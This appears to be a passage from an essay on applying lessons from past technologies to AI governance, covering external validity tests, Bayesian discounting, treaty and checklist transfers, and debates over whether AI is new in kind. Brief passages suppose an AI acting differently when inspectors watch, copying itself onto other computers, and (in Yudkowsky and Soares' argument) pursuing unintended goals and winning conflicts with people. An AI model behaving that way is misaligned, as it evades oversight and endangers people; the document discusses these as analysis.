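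Slough and Tyson object to the idea behind such equations, that every study samples one grand population. In research on how economic shocks affect conflict, that population would have to include every shock that has happened or ever could. The technologies that states have tried to control aren't a sample from a well-defined population either. I think the equation is still a useful checklist for drawing lessons about AI from history, but nobody could put numbers on its terms.

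Findley and colleagues also offer three criteria that don't require numbers:

- *Model utility* is whether the claim rests on a clearly described mechanism, at a useful level of abstraction, instead of on a particular estimate. "Inspectors measure plutonium" can't apply to AI, but "outsiders monitor a scarce input that every developer needs" can.
- *Scope plausibility* is whether the researcher named the target population in advance, chose cases that can represent it or chose them for a theoretical reason, and considered how the mechanism interacts with its setting.
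- *Specification credibility* is whether the claim could turn out to be false, and whether the researcher can defend the assumptions behind it.

Few studies would meet all three. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% mentioned external validity, but very few had a section on it. Of the works discussed earlier, Vaynman and Volpe's does well on scope because it defines its population, while the California report does badly because it doesn't define one.

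### The convex hull test

King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* proposes a way to measure how far a new case is from past ones, which Findley and colleagues' criteria don't do. The method needs only a list of features for each case and no information about outcomes.

They begin from the fact that one can calculate an answer from a statistical model for any question, however absurd. If a linear model links one more year of education to $1,000 more in annual income, it also implies that 50 more years would bring $50,000. Two models can fit the existing data equally well and still disagree greatly about cases far from the data, where there is no evidence to choose between them. King and Zeng call this *model dependence*, and they prove that the room for it grows with distance:

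difference between the two predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance

If two models roughly agree at the center of the data, their predictions for a new case can differ by at most about (L₁ + L₂) times its distance from that center, where L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes each model allows. With slopes of 2 and 3, the predictions can differ by at most about 5 at a distance of 1, and by at most about 20 at a distance of 4. This is an upper limit, so the models may still agree about a distant case.

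The next step is to decide what counts as far away. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng (2007) imagine researchers who know how much foreign aid countries received after one natural disaster in a year and after three. Estimating the aid after two disasters is interpolation, because two lies between the observed values. Estimating it after four is extrapolation, where even a slight bend in the curve relating disasters to aid can change the answer a great deal.

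With several features, the equivalent of "between" is the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. With two features, it is the polygon a rubber band would form if stretched around the points and released.

Suppose we score five past technologies from 0 to 10 on military value and on commercial use, and get (1,9), (2,7), (8,3), (6,6) and (3,4). A new technology scores (4,6). These scores are also invented. A point lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points, with no negative weights. Here 4 parts of (2,7), 5 parts of (6,6) and 2 parts of (3,4) will do:

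- military value: (4 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 11 = 4
- commercial use: (4 × 7 + 5 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 11 = 6

So the new technology lies inside, and a prediction about it would be an interpolation, although none of the five is identical to it.

King and Zeng applied the test to research on the effects of democracy. Asking what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 is an interpolation, because the data include autocracies similar to Poland. Asking the same about Canada in 1996 is an extrapolation, because no autocracy was similar enough to Canada. They then imagined every full democracy in the data as an autocracy and every autocracy as a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 resulting cases (each one country in one year) fell inside the hull. Researchers who estimate the effect of democracy from all these countries together are therefore often extrapolating without noticing.

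A case can lie inside the hull and still have no near neighbors if the data form a ring around an empty middle. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance between two cases by averaging their differences on all features, each taken as a share of that feature's range. In the invented example, the new technology is 0.14 from its nearest neighbor, (6,6), and 0.54 from the most distant case, (8,3).

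### A feature that only AI has

If we add a third feature, the ability to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, all five past technologies score 0 and the new one scores 10. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so the new technology falls outside the hull whatever its scores on the first two features.

One can therefore easily show that AI lies outside the range of past cases, but the same was true of earlier technologies when they were new. Nuclear weapons were the first weapons that could destroy a city with a single bomb, and recombinant DNA was the first technique that let biologists splice genes from one species into another. Described in enough detail, almost any new technology has some feature that no earlier one had. If falling outside the range were enough to invalidate a lesson, nobody could have learned anything from one technology about the next.

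The new feature matters only if it changes the effect that the lesson describes. King and Zeng similarly note that a researcher who includes squared terms or products of variables that don't belong in the relationship may wrongly conclude that a question requires extrapolation.

AI's ability to act without direction has no obvious bearing on whether a government can restrict exports of a chip that only a few companies make. It could matter a great deal for inspections, because an AI system might behave differently when an inspector is present, whereas a missile doesn't. Whether AI falls inside the hull of past cases can therefore depend on which lesson is being applied.

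The opposite mistake is to leave out a feature that matters. In the example, the new technology was inside the hull only until the third feature was included. Analysts can get the result they want by keeping the list of features short so that a precedent applies, or by adding features until it doesn't. As with scope conditions, they should derive the list from the mechanism and settle it in advance.

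### Is the test too strict?

Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides criticized King and Zeng's diagnostics in 2009. They ran simulations in which they knew the true relationship, and the diagnostics often indicated a risk of extrapolation where there was none, more so when there were few cases relative to the number of features. They concluded that the test was too severe for many data sets in political science. Sambanis had a stake in the question, since King and Zeng had used their test to argue that the main finding of his and Michael Doyle's study of UN peacebuilding rested on cases too far from the data.

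A result from geometry supports the critics. If ten past cases are drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric around the new case, which makes the new case as typical as possible, the chance that it falls outside their convex hull is 2% with two features, 50% with five and 98% with eight.

King and Zeng replied that the critics' alternative measures depend on assumptions that nobody can test with the data. The hull test is too cautious for a researcher who already knows the true form of the relationship and can extrapolate safely. But researchers rarely know this, and checks for model dependence show how much an answer relies on such assumptions.

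King and Zeng's caution is justified for AI, because nobody knows the mathematical form of the relationship between a technology's features and the success of attempts to control it. But the other side also has a point, because with about ten past cases and five features, the test would place even a perfectly typical technology outside the hull half the time. We would then learn almost nothing about AI in particular from finding it outside. The test is more informative with two or three features that the mechanism depends on.

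King and Zeng also point out that searching for a better model doesn't help when a question lies far from the data. The researcher needs better data, better theory or a different question. Researchers studying AI inspections changed their question when they turned from tracking software to tracking chips.

### Giving distant cases less weight

An analyst who thinks the old cases are distant but not worthless can count them at a discount, as in Bartels's proposal for dealing with effects that change over time. The *power prior*, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, does this within Bayesian statistics. In that approach, a researcher begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the evidence, and then updates it. With a power prior, they raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1:

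belief after counting the old cases ∝ (likelihood of the old cases)^a × initial prior

The power a plays the part of Bartels's weight.

For success rates, this is simple counting. Suppose 2 of 8 past attempts to control a dangerous technology succeeded (again, invented numbers). A uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the mean estimate is (2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.30. If each case gets a quarter weight, the eight cases count as two and the two successes as half of one, so the mean is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.375.

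The estimate rose although nobody had learned anything encouraging about AI. The two imaginary cases made up a fifth of the total at full weight and half of it at a quarter weight, and they have a success rate of 50%. Discounting a poor record therefore pulled the estimate toward the prior. With a skeptical prior that is also worth two cases but expects success only 10% of the time, discounting the same record has the opposite effect:

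| Weight on the old cases | Mean with a uniform prior | Mean with a skeptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Anyone who heavily discounts the historical cases has to defend their choice of prior, because it then determines much of the answer. Calling the uniform prior neutral isn't a sufficient defense, because its mean implies that attempts to control a dangerous technology succeed half the time. It would be better to base the prior on a broader group of cases, such as all attempts at arms control, although the choice of group also needs defending.

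An analyst also needs to justify the weight given to each case. That weight could depend on the case's distance from AI, but no formula converts a distance of 0.14 or 0.54 into a weight. It should also depend on the lesson being drawn, because the nuclear cases may deserve a high weight for a claim about monitoring scarce materials and a low one for a claim about fast-changing software.

Discounting the past cases correctly increases the uncertainty. With the uniform prior, the standard deviation of the estimate grows from 0.14 to 0.22 when their weight falls to a quarter. Evidence from AI itself would reduce the uncertainty again, since AI cases count fully. If one of the first four attempts to control AI succeeded, the estimate with the uniform prior would be 0.29 with the past cases at full weight and 0.31 at a quarter weight. With the skeptical prior, it would be 0.23 and 0.21. After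 only four AI cases, the weight would hardly affect the estimate, though the choice of prior still would.

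## What happened when lessons moved between earlier technologies?

Most lessons from past technologies have had little time to succeed or fail in AI. But people have carried lessons between earlier technologies for decades, and we know the results of many of those attempts, each of which is a test of external validity. Diplomats used the ozone treaty as a model for a climate treaty, arms controllers took inspection from nuclear material to chemical and then biological weapons, and surgeons took the checklist from pilots.

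### The ozone treaty as a model for climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and governments later agreed to end CFC use. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95%.

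According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the Montreal Protocol was a model for the 1992 UN climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The lesson was roughly that emissions will fall if governments accept numerical targets with deadlines, stricter for rich countries than for poor ones. The Kyoto Protocol accordingly required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

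*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares what the Montreal and Kyoto protocols offered the United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Its dollar figures are in 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits to the US | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected costs to the US | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| US Senate | 80–2 for strong controls, then unanimous ratification | 95–0 against any treaty without limits for developing countries |
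| Developing countries | Ten years' grace, then cuts, with money to help | No limits |
| Penalties | Trade sanctions | None |

The Environmental Protection Agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, so the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if no other country had joined. The cuts were also cheap. The government had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international controls in 1986 after making progress on substitutes. By contrast, one influential estimate found that the Kyoto Protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

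Sunstein warns that two treaties are only two data points. But the treaties involved many countries, and his explanation gains some support because it also accounts for governments that changed sides. Britain resisted CFC controls when one of its companies was a leading exporter, then favored climate targets when its emissions were already 5% below the 1990 level and its target was 8% below. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10%, more than its target required, because the East German economy had collapsed. Russia promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level when they were already 30% below it.

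The Kyoto figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from a book published in 2000, three years after the Senate vote, so they can't have influenced the senators. Sunstein claims only that officials had a rough sense of the balance of costs and benefits. Even that sense was contested, since the Clinton administration had estimated that the treaty would add $70 to $110 to a family's yearly energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, expected the treaty's total benefits to exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply, but doubted that they would. Magraw (2008), who headed an environmental law center, rejected Sunstein's cost-benefit approach to climate altogether and stressed instead that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. That is also a reason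 replacing fossil fuels costs more than replacing CFCs, so his explanation overlaps with Sunstein's.

Other writers blame politics. *The Wrong Trousers* (Prins, 2007) argues that Kyoto was doomed because it was a product of summits. A Foreign Service Journal article (2010) still recommended Montreal's lessons to climate negotiators, but observed that the United States had tried to develop domestic policy through the Kyoto talks, which usually doesn't work. The domestic ban on CFCs had come nine years before the treaty. The political explanation is hard to separate from cost, since a cheap ban is easier to pass at home first.

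### Copying the wrong part

Kyoto was also an incomplete copy of Montreal, because it left out the trade sanctions. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett lists credible sanctions among the reasons Montreal succeeded. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he had argued that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Few goods contained CFCs, whereas making almost anything uses energy, so climate sanctions would disrupt far more trade. If he is right, Kyoto's negotiators couldn't simply have added sanctions like Montreal's.

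In *Enforcing International Law* (2000, first presented in 1999), Victor described how climate negotiators based their system for dealing with violations on the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure, in which a committee reviews countries that fall behind. Victor complained that diplomats kept reusing this procedure while paying little attention to whether and why it had worked.

He found that it worked in easy cases. The hardest case came in the mid-1990s, when Russia was going to miss the deadline for ending CFC use and refused to supply even estimated data. It cooperated only after the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, offered to pay much of the cost if the committee approved Russia's plans, and after Western governments unofficially threatened sanctions. None of this was in the treaty's formal procedure, so someone who read only the treaty would have copied the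 committee and missed the money and threats behind it.

The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries had cost about $1 billion. Victor also calculated that a similar fund for climate might need tens or hundreds of billions just to slow warming.

Measures of compliance with the Kyoto Protocol depend on which countries are included and whether purchased credits count. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, studied the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than they had promised, and they complied by buying credits from elsewhere. The 36 do not include the United States, which never ratified the protocol, or Canada, which withdrew. Victor had explained that high compliance can be misleading because governments mostly sign environmental treaties that ask for little more than they already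 plan to do.

It is less clear whether the treaty itself reduced emissions. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, compared major emitters with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of other countries used to estimate what each emitter would have emitted without a target. They found very little evidence of a reduction. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, applied a generalized version of the method to industrialized countries and found that the treaty did reduce emissions. Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* gives her estimate as about 7% below what emissions would otherwise have been.

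### Transfers that did better than expected

The United States began trading permits to emit sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, under a 1990 law. Kyoto's planners wanted to do the same for greenhouse gases, but Victor predicted that the idea would be "still-born". Governments would have to divide up permits worth perhaps $2.3 trillion, and American legislators would not accept a windfall of about $100 billion for Russia and Ukraine.

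The European Union opened a carbon market in 2005. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that it cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tons between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% compared with no market, even though permits were cheap. That is almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The estimate depends on a model of Europe without the market, in a period that includes a deep recession. Victor was wrong about whether carbon trading could start, but right that it would need strong courts in the countries where buyers were based, which the EU had.

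Governments also applied Montreal's design to part of the climate problem. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs, with grace periods, money for poorer countries and limits on trade with non-members. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022. Barrett had recommended in 2008 that governments address climate change through separate agreements for individual gases.

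The HFC case is a useful comparison because it involves climate change and the same Senate. As with CFCs, relatively few companies made HFCs, and American manufacturers already had substitutes to sell. But governments were amending a treaty that already had members, staff and a fund, so the case isn't a pure test of those conditions.

### From nuclear to chemical to biological inspection

IAEA inspectors can rely on counting nuclear material because a bomb needs a minimum amount of it. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. But counting the material a state declares doesn't reveal secret sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons program while under IAEA safeguards.

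The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applied the design to chemicals. States declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent body in The Hague visit them. One condition that had helped with nuclear material was missing, because thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could go into weapons. But armies need poison gas by the ton, and the chemicals that matter can be listed. The negotiators adapted the design by setting quantity thresholds and letting companies cover equipment irrelevant to an inspection. During the talks, several governments tested inspections at their own chemical plants, and much of the chemical industry supported the treaty.

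By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tons. They have done much worse with what states don't declare, a weakness that carried over from the nuclear system along with its strength in checking declarations. Syria joined in 2013, handed over some 1,300 tons of chemicals, and used chemical weapons again in later years. The convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member ever demanded one of Syria.

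The chemical weapons model proved harder to apply to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous program after signing it. From 1995 to 2001, a group of member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits broadly like those used for chemical weapons. The talks collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on July 25, 2001, and said that further changes could not rescue it. He argued that an approach that had worked for other weapons was unworkable for biological ones, and that it would put American defense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.

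The main missing condition is a stock that can't be replaced quickly. A milligram of bacteria becomes about a kilogram after 20 doublings, and some species can double that often within a day if they have enough nutrients. A state could therefore destroy its stock before a visit and grow another afterwards, so a count of declared material would prove little. Breweries and vaccine plants also commonly use the same equipment, and drug companies feared losing valuable strains and processes to visitors.

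Mahley's government may have had other reasons to reject the protocol. The Bush administration had rejected Kyoto in March 2001, four months earlier, and announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that December. It was also running secret biological defense projects, some of which the New York Times revealed in September. Another administration might have accepted a weaker protocol, and many US allies wanted one. Acceptance would have shown that states could agree on the design, but not that inspectors could detect cheating.

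UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons program in Iraq in the 1990s. An important clue was that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. The inspectors were working in a defeated country under sanctions, with far greater powers than the protocol would have given them. Biological inspection can therefore work, but it has worked best under conditions that no great power would accept for itself.

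### Checklists from the cockpit to the operating room

In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed at an Ohio airfield because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Army pilots responded by writing a short preflight checklist. The lesson is that checklists prevent accidents because skilled people under pressure forget steps they know. The surgeon Atul Gawande and a World Health Organization team drew on this lesson, with advice from Boeing, to design a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team stops before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and antibiotics.

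Alex Haynes, Gawande and colleagues tested the list in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after.

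| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals and by about 8% in Ontario, where the fall could have been chance. Ontario's sample was large enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, while the odds in the eight hospitals fell by about 47%.

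Differences between patients and hospitals may explain part of the gap. Ontario's death rate was already half that of the eight hospitals in the original study, which included sites in Tanzania, India and the Philippines. In the study's four high-income hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been chance. But complications in those four fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and one of them was in Toronto, so location alone doesn't explain why Ontario's complication rate barely changed.

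The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and surgical teams who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care in general. The measured use of six basic safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to have halved deaths.

Another explanation is that the treatment changed. The eight hospitals had local leaders who introduced the list, trained staff and followed up. Ontario's hospitals had a reporting requirement, which a nurse could satisfy by ticking boxes. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely reason for the failure was that teams weren't really using the list. If he was right, this was a failure of construct validity, because the Ontario study is evidence about a reporting rule rather than about checklists.

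Later studies support Leape's view. When two Norwegian hospitals introduced the list in one surgical department after another, in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, the death rate at 14 hospitals that completed a long program of training and coaching fell from 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at 44 others rose slightly. The hospitals chose whether to finish the program, so the ones that did may have been improving anyway.

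### Did anyone name the missing conditions in advance?

The best evidence is a warning made before the transfer failed, and Kyoto drew several. The Senate passed its resolution five months before the Kyoto conference. Barrett warned in 1998 that the treaty might be very costly and miss its promised cuts, and Victor described its gaps in enforcement and funding before President Bush rejected the treaty.

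The people whose warnings proved right also made forecasts that proved wrong. Besides writing off emissions trading, Victor (2001), in *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol and the Struggle to Slow Global Warming*, thought the treaty unlikely to take effect, but it did in 2005. Sunstein judged from 2003 emissions that most EU members would probably miss their targets, but all of them complied. In an earlier example from weapons inspection, a 1968 British working paper concluded that verification in the usual sense was impossible for both chemical and biological weapons, which was a fair forecast for biological weapons but too pessimistic for chemical ones.

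The best warning for surgery came from aviation itself. Two American airliners crashed on takeoff in 1987 and 1988 because their wing flaps weren't set, although both crews had a checklist that covered flaps. In 1990 Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener published a NASA study of why pilots skip or rush through checklists, a problem airlines had despite training and supervision meant to prevent it. A health official who asked what made checklists work in aviation, instead of whether they worked, could have learned two decades before the Ontario study that issuing a list was not enough.

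These records suggest that people can often name a missing condition in advance, but they also name conditions that turn out not to matter or that someone finds a way around. Nobody has counted the warnings that proved false, so we can't say how often a plausible objection to transferring a lesson is right.

### What a few chosen examples can support

These cases can't show how often transfers succeed, because the rate depends on which cases are included. If we count the chemical convention, the eight-hospital trial, carbon trading and the HFC agreement as successes, and Kyoto, the biological protocol and Ontario as failures, 4 of 7 transfers worked. Without carbon trading and HFCs, which were included because they did better than expected, the count is 2 of 5. Successful transfers are also easy to miss, because people tend to forget that the design was borrowed. Few people now think of Europe's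 carbon market as an American idea for reducing acid rain.

The failures aren't independent either. The same American administration rejected Kyoto and the biological protocol within five months, so a government hostile to treaties could partly explain both. It can't fully explain Kyoto's trouble, because the Senate's 95–0 vote came while Bill Clinton was president.

The comparisons within each story are more informative than the total. Chemical and biological weapons received similar inspection plans within a decade, HFCs and carbon dioxide both warm the planet, and hospitals in Ontario and the original trial used much the same checklist. In each pair, the transfer did better where a condition its mechanism needed was present. These conditions were weapons that take tons of material, cheap substitutes for the gas, and surgical teams that actually stop and talk. Each pair also differed in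 other ways, including the president in office and the money at stake.

Some of these conditions could have been tested on a small scale before anyone relied on them. During the chemical negotiations, governments did this by sending trial inspectors into their own factories. Ontario could have introduced the checklist in a few randomly chosen hospitals first, as the Norwegian researchers did with departments, to see whether surgical teams used it.

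## Is AI too new for any past case to apply?

When a lesson from one earlier technology didn't apply to another, the reason was usually a missing condition, which people had sometimes identified in advance. A more radical objection to using history is that AI differs so much from every earlier technology that checking conditions one by one is pointless. People who say this may mean any of three things. AI could be new in *kind*, because it can act without a person directing each step and can help build its own successors. It could be new in *degree*, because it spreads faster, reaches more activities and attracts more private money than earlier technologies did. Or only the *combination* could be new, if each feature has a precedent but no earlier technology had them all.

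Each claim would undermine some lessons and leave others alone:

| AI is new in | What is new | A lesson this would undermine | A lesson it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | It acts without direction and helps build its successors | Dangerous material stays where people put it, so inspectors can control it by counting | Governments join a treaty when its benefits to them exceed its costs |
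| Degree | Speed, breadth and private funding | Societies have decades to adjust to a general-purpose technology | Companies that know about hidden harms may mislead the public |
| Combination | The whole set of features | Lawsuits and long studies expose hidden harms in time to act | Inspectors who see only declared sites miss secret ones |

If an AI system copied itself onto other computers, counting copies would no longer work for inspectors, but this would not change how a government weighs the benefits and drawbacks of signing an agreement. Private funding makes the tobacco lesson more relevant to AI than to a state laboratory.

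### Machines that help build their successors

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Developers create a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well in training, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the system will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system much more capable than people to pursue goals that only partly resemble the intended ones, and to win any conflict over them. People have usually been able to learn from serious failures of earlier technologies, as when pilots adopted checklists after a bomber crashed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive the first serious failure of such an AI system to learn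 from it.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares use past cases throughout their book. They compare AI development to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes do serious damage and are hard to correct. Their main precedent is natural selection, which favored humans who left more descendants but produced people who use contraception. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten paraphrased the point as the difference between knowing what your creator wants and wanting it yourself.

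Evolution is only one case of selection shaping behavior. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs get along with people. Breeders resemble AI developers more than natural selection does, because they had a purpose and could reject animals they disliked. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that no breeder had to control a dog smarter than the breeder. But both sides would then accept that precedents are relevant and be arguing about which one is closer.

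*Recursive self-improvement* is the idea that each generation of AI builds a better one, which then does the same. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, describes AI agents that build their next versions as a public milestone for every leading American lab. It predicts that the labs' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. It also allows that automated research might only speed up familiar kinds of progress.

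Technologies that speed up research have existed before. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone has one, with two types that have longer-lived effects: general-purpose technologies, which spread widely and prompt many further inventions, and inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope. Machine tools come even closer to self-improvement, since a lathe can cut the parts for a better lathe, but a machinist still had to design it. AI would be new if it could improve itself without a person doing an essential part of the work, so the strength of the claim that no past case applies depends on how much of the work people still do.

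### Hanson and Yudkowsky on which transitions count

In 2008, on a blog they both wrote for, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one small project with a sufficiently capable AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They disagreed about which earlier events to compare this scenario to.

Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years or so in industrial times. The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry about 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Even so, he expected the next transition to spread as farming and industry had, from the first places to adopt them to later ones, without one group taking everything.

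Yudkowsky thought the important question was who or what did the designing. Natural selection designed brains, and brains designed tools, writing and science. The brain stayed much the same throughout farming and industry, so no event on Hanson's list shows what happens when the designer can be redesigned. Yudkowsky's preferred precedent was the arrival of human brains, which differed fairly modestly from those of other apes but had enormous consequences. Someone extrapolating from the earlier pace of evolution would have missed their arrival.

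Yudkowsky is right that a condition that never varied could matter a great deal, like the dry air in the gunpowder example. But pointing to it doesn't show how much it matters or in which direction. His own best precedent is a single event, and Hanson's two jumps are hardly better. Which precedent to use depends on the lesson being drawn. Hanson's transitions offer relevant evidence about whether rivals can copy a leader's advance, because farmers and factory owners did copy one another, but almost no evidence about how fast a system could improve with no human in the loop.

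Arguments like this one often turn into disputes over who is taking the "outside view". The term originally meant predicting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had studied the research on forecasting tournaments, used to urge people to take the outside view more often. But *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommended dropping the term because people had stretched it to cover analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and suspicion of strange ideas, which lack the evidence that supports predicting from similar cases. The post opens with someone's remark that nobody has seen a takeoff of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), so the outside view is all we have. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there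 had been many takeoffs.

A term can be worth keeping even when people misuse it, and asking how similar cases turned out is still a useful habit. But Kokotajlo's more precise vocabulary helps with AI. The claim that people have always feared new machines and been wrong is a base rate only if someone has listed the fears and checked the outcomes. Otherwise it is an analogy combined with a dislike of alarming claims. Hanson's doubling times are at least a small set of cases with numbers that critics can dispute.

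### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument for continuity between AI and earlier technologies. Its authors, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and then workplaces, laws and habits slowly adjust. Each step limits how fast AI can affect society, and a more capable model removes only some of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

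Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use factory electrification as the historical model. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took about a generation. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, reports the same pattern for steam, electricity, and information and communication technology, which all had large effects on productivity after a lag. The lag was substantial for steam and electricity but less so for information and communication technology, so the pattern fits least well for the technology most like AI.

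In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) concludes from earlier general-purpose technologies that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, and that they usually do so gradually and unevenly because of frictions. But he adds that AI could prove to be a revolutionary technology, a rarer class, if it ends up replacing human labor. On his view, it is reasonable to expect gradual change while people use AI as a tool, but less so as AI takes over the work.

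In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view and said that "normal" had misled some readers, because they did not mean mundane or predictable. They said "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to accept a gradual path to something like AGI within a few decades, and that few people would call such a world normal. The education writer Audrey Watters, in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the label as a rhetorical choice and declines to adopt it. These objections concern the name, not the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A technology could replace most human work over forty years and still stay within those limits.

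The more important dispute concerns recursive self-improvement. In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the writer Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that they hardly discussed it. They answered in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and can't be removed by better technical design. Their favorite example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

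That example is convincing for air traffic control but less so for an AI laboratory, where a single organization's staff build the tools, understand them and face few rules about using them. The speed limits should be weakest there. A lab could automate its own research while hospitals and courts were still writing their first AI policies. It would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, which are also external limits, so the guide's argument still holds in a narrower form.

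Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have shifted on this point. In September 2025, they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's first claim was that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. That is a scope condition, stated before the outcome was known. He still denied that any milestone reached in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

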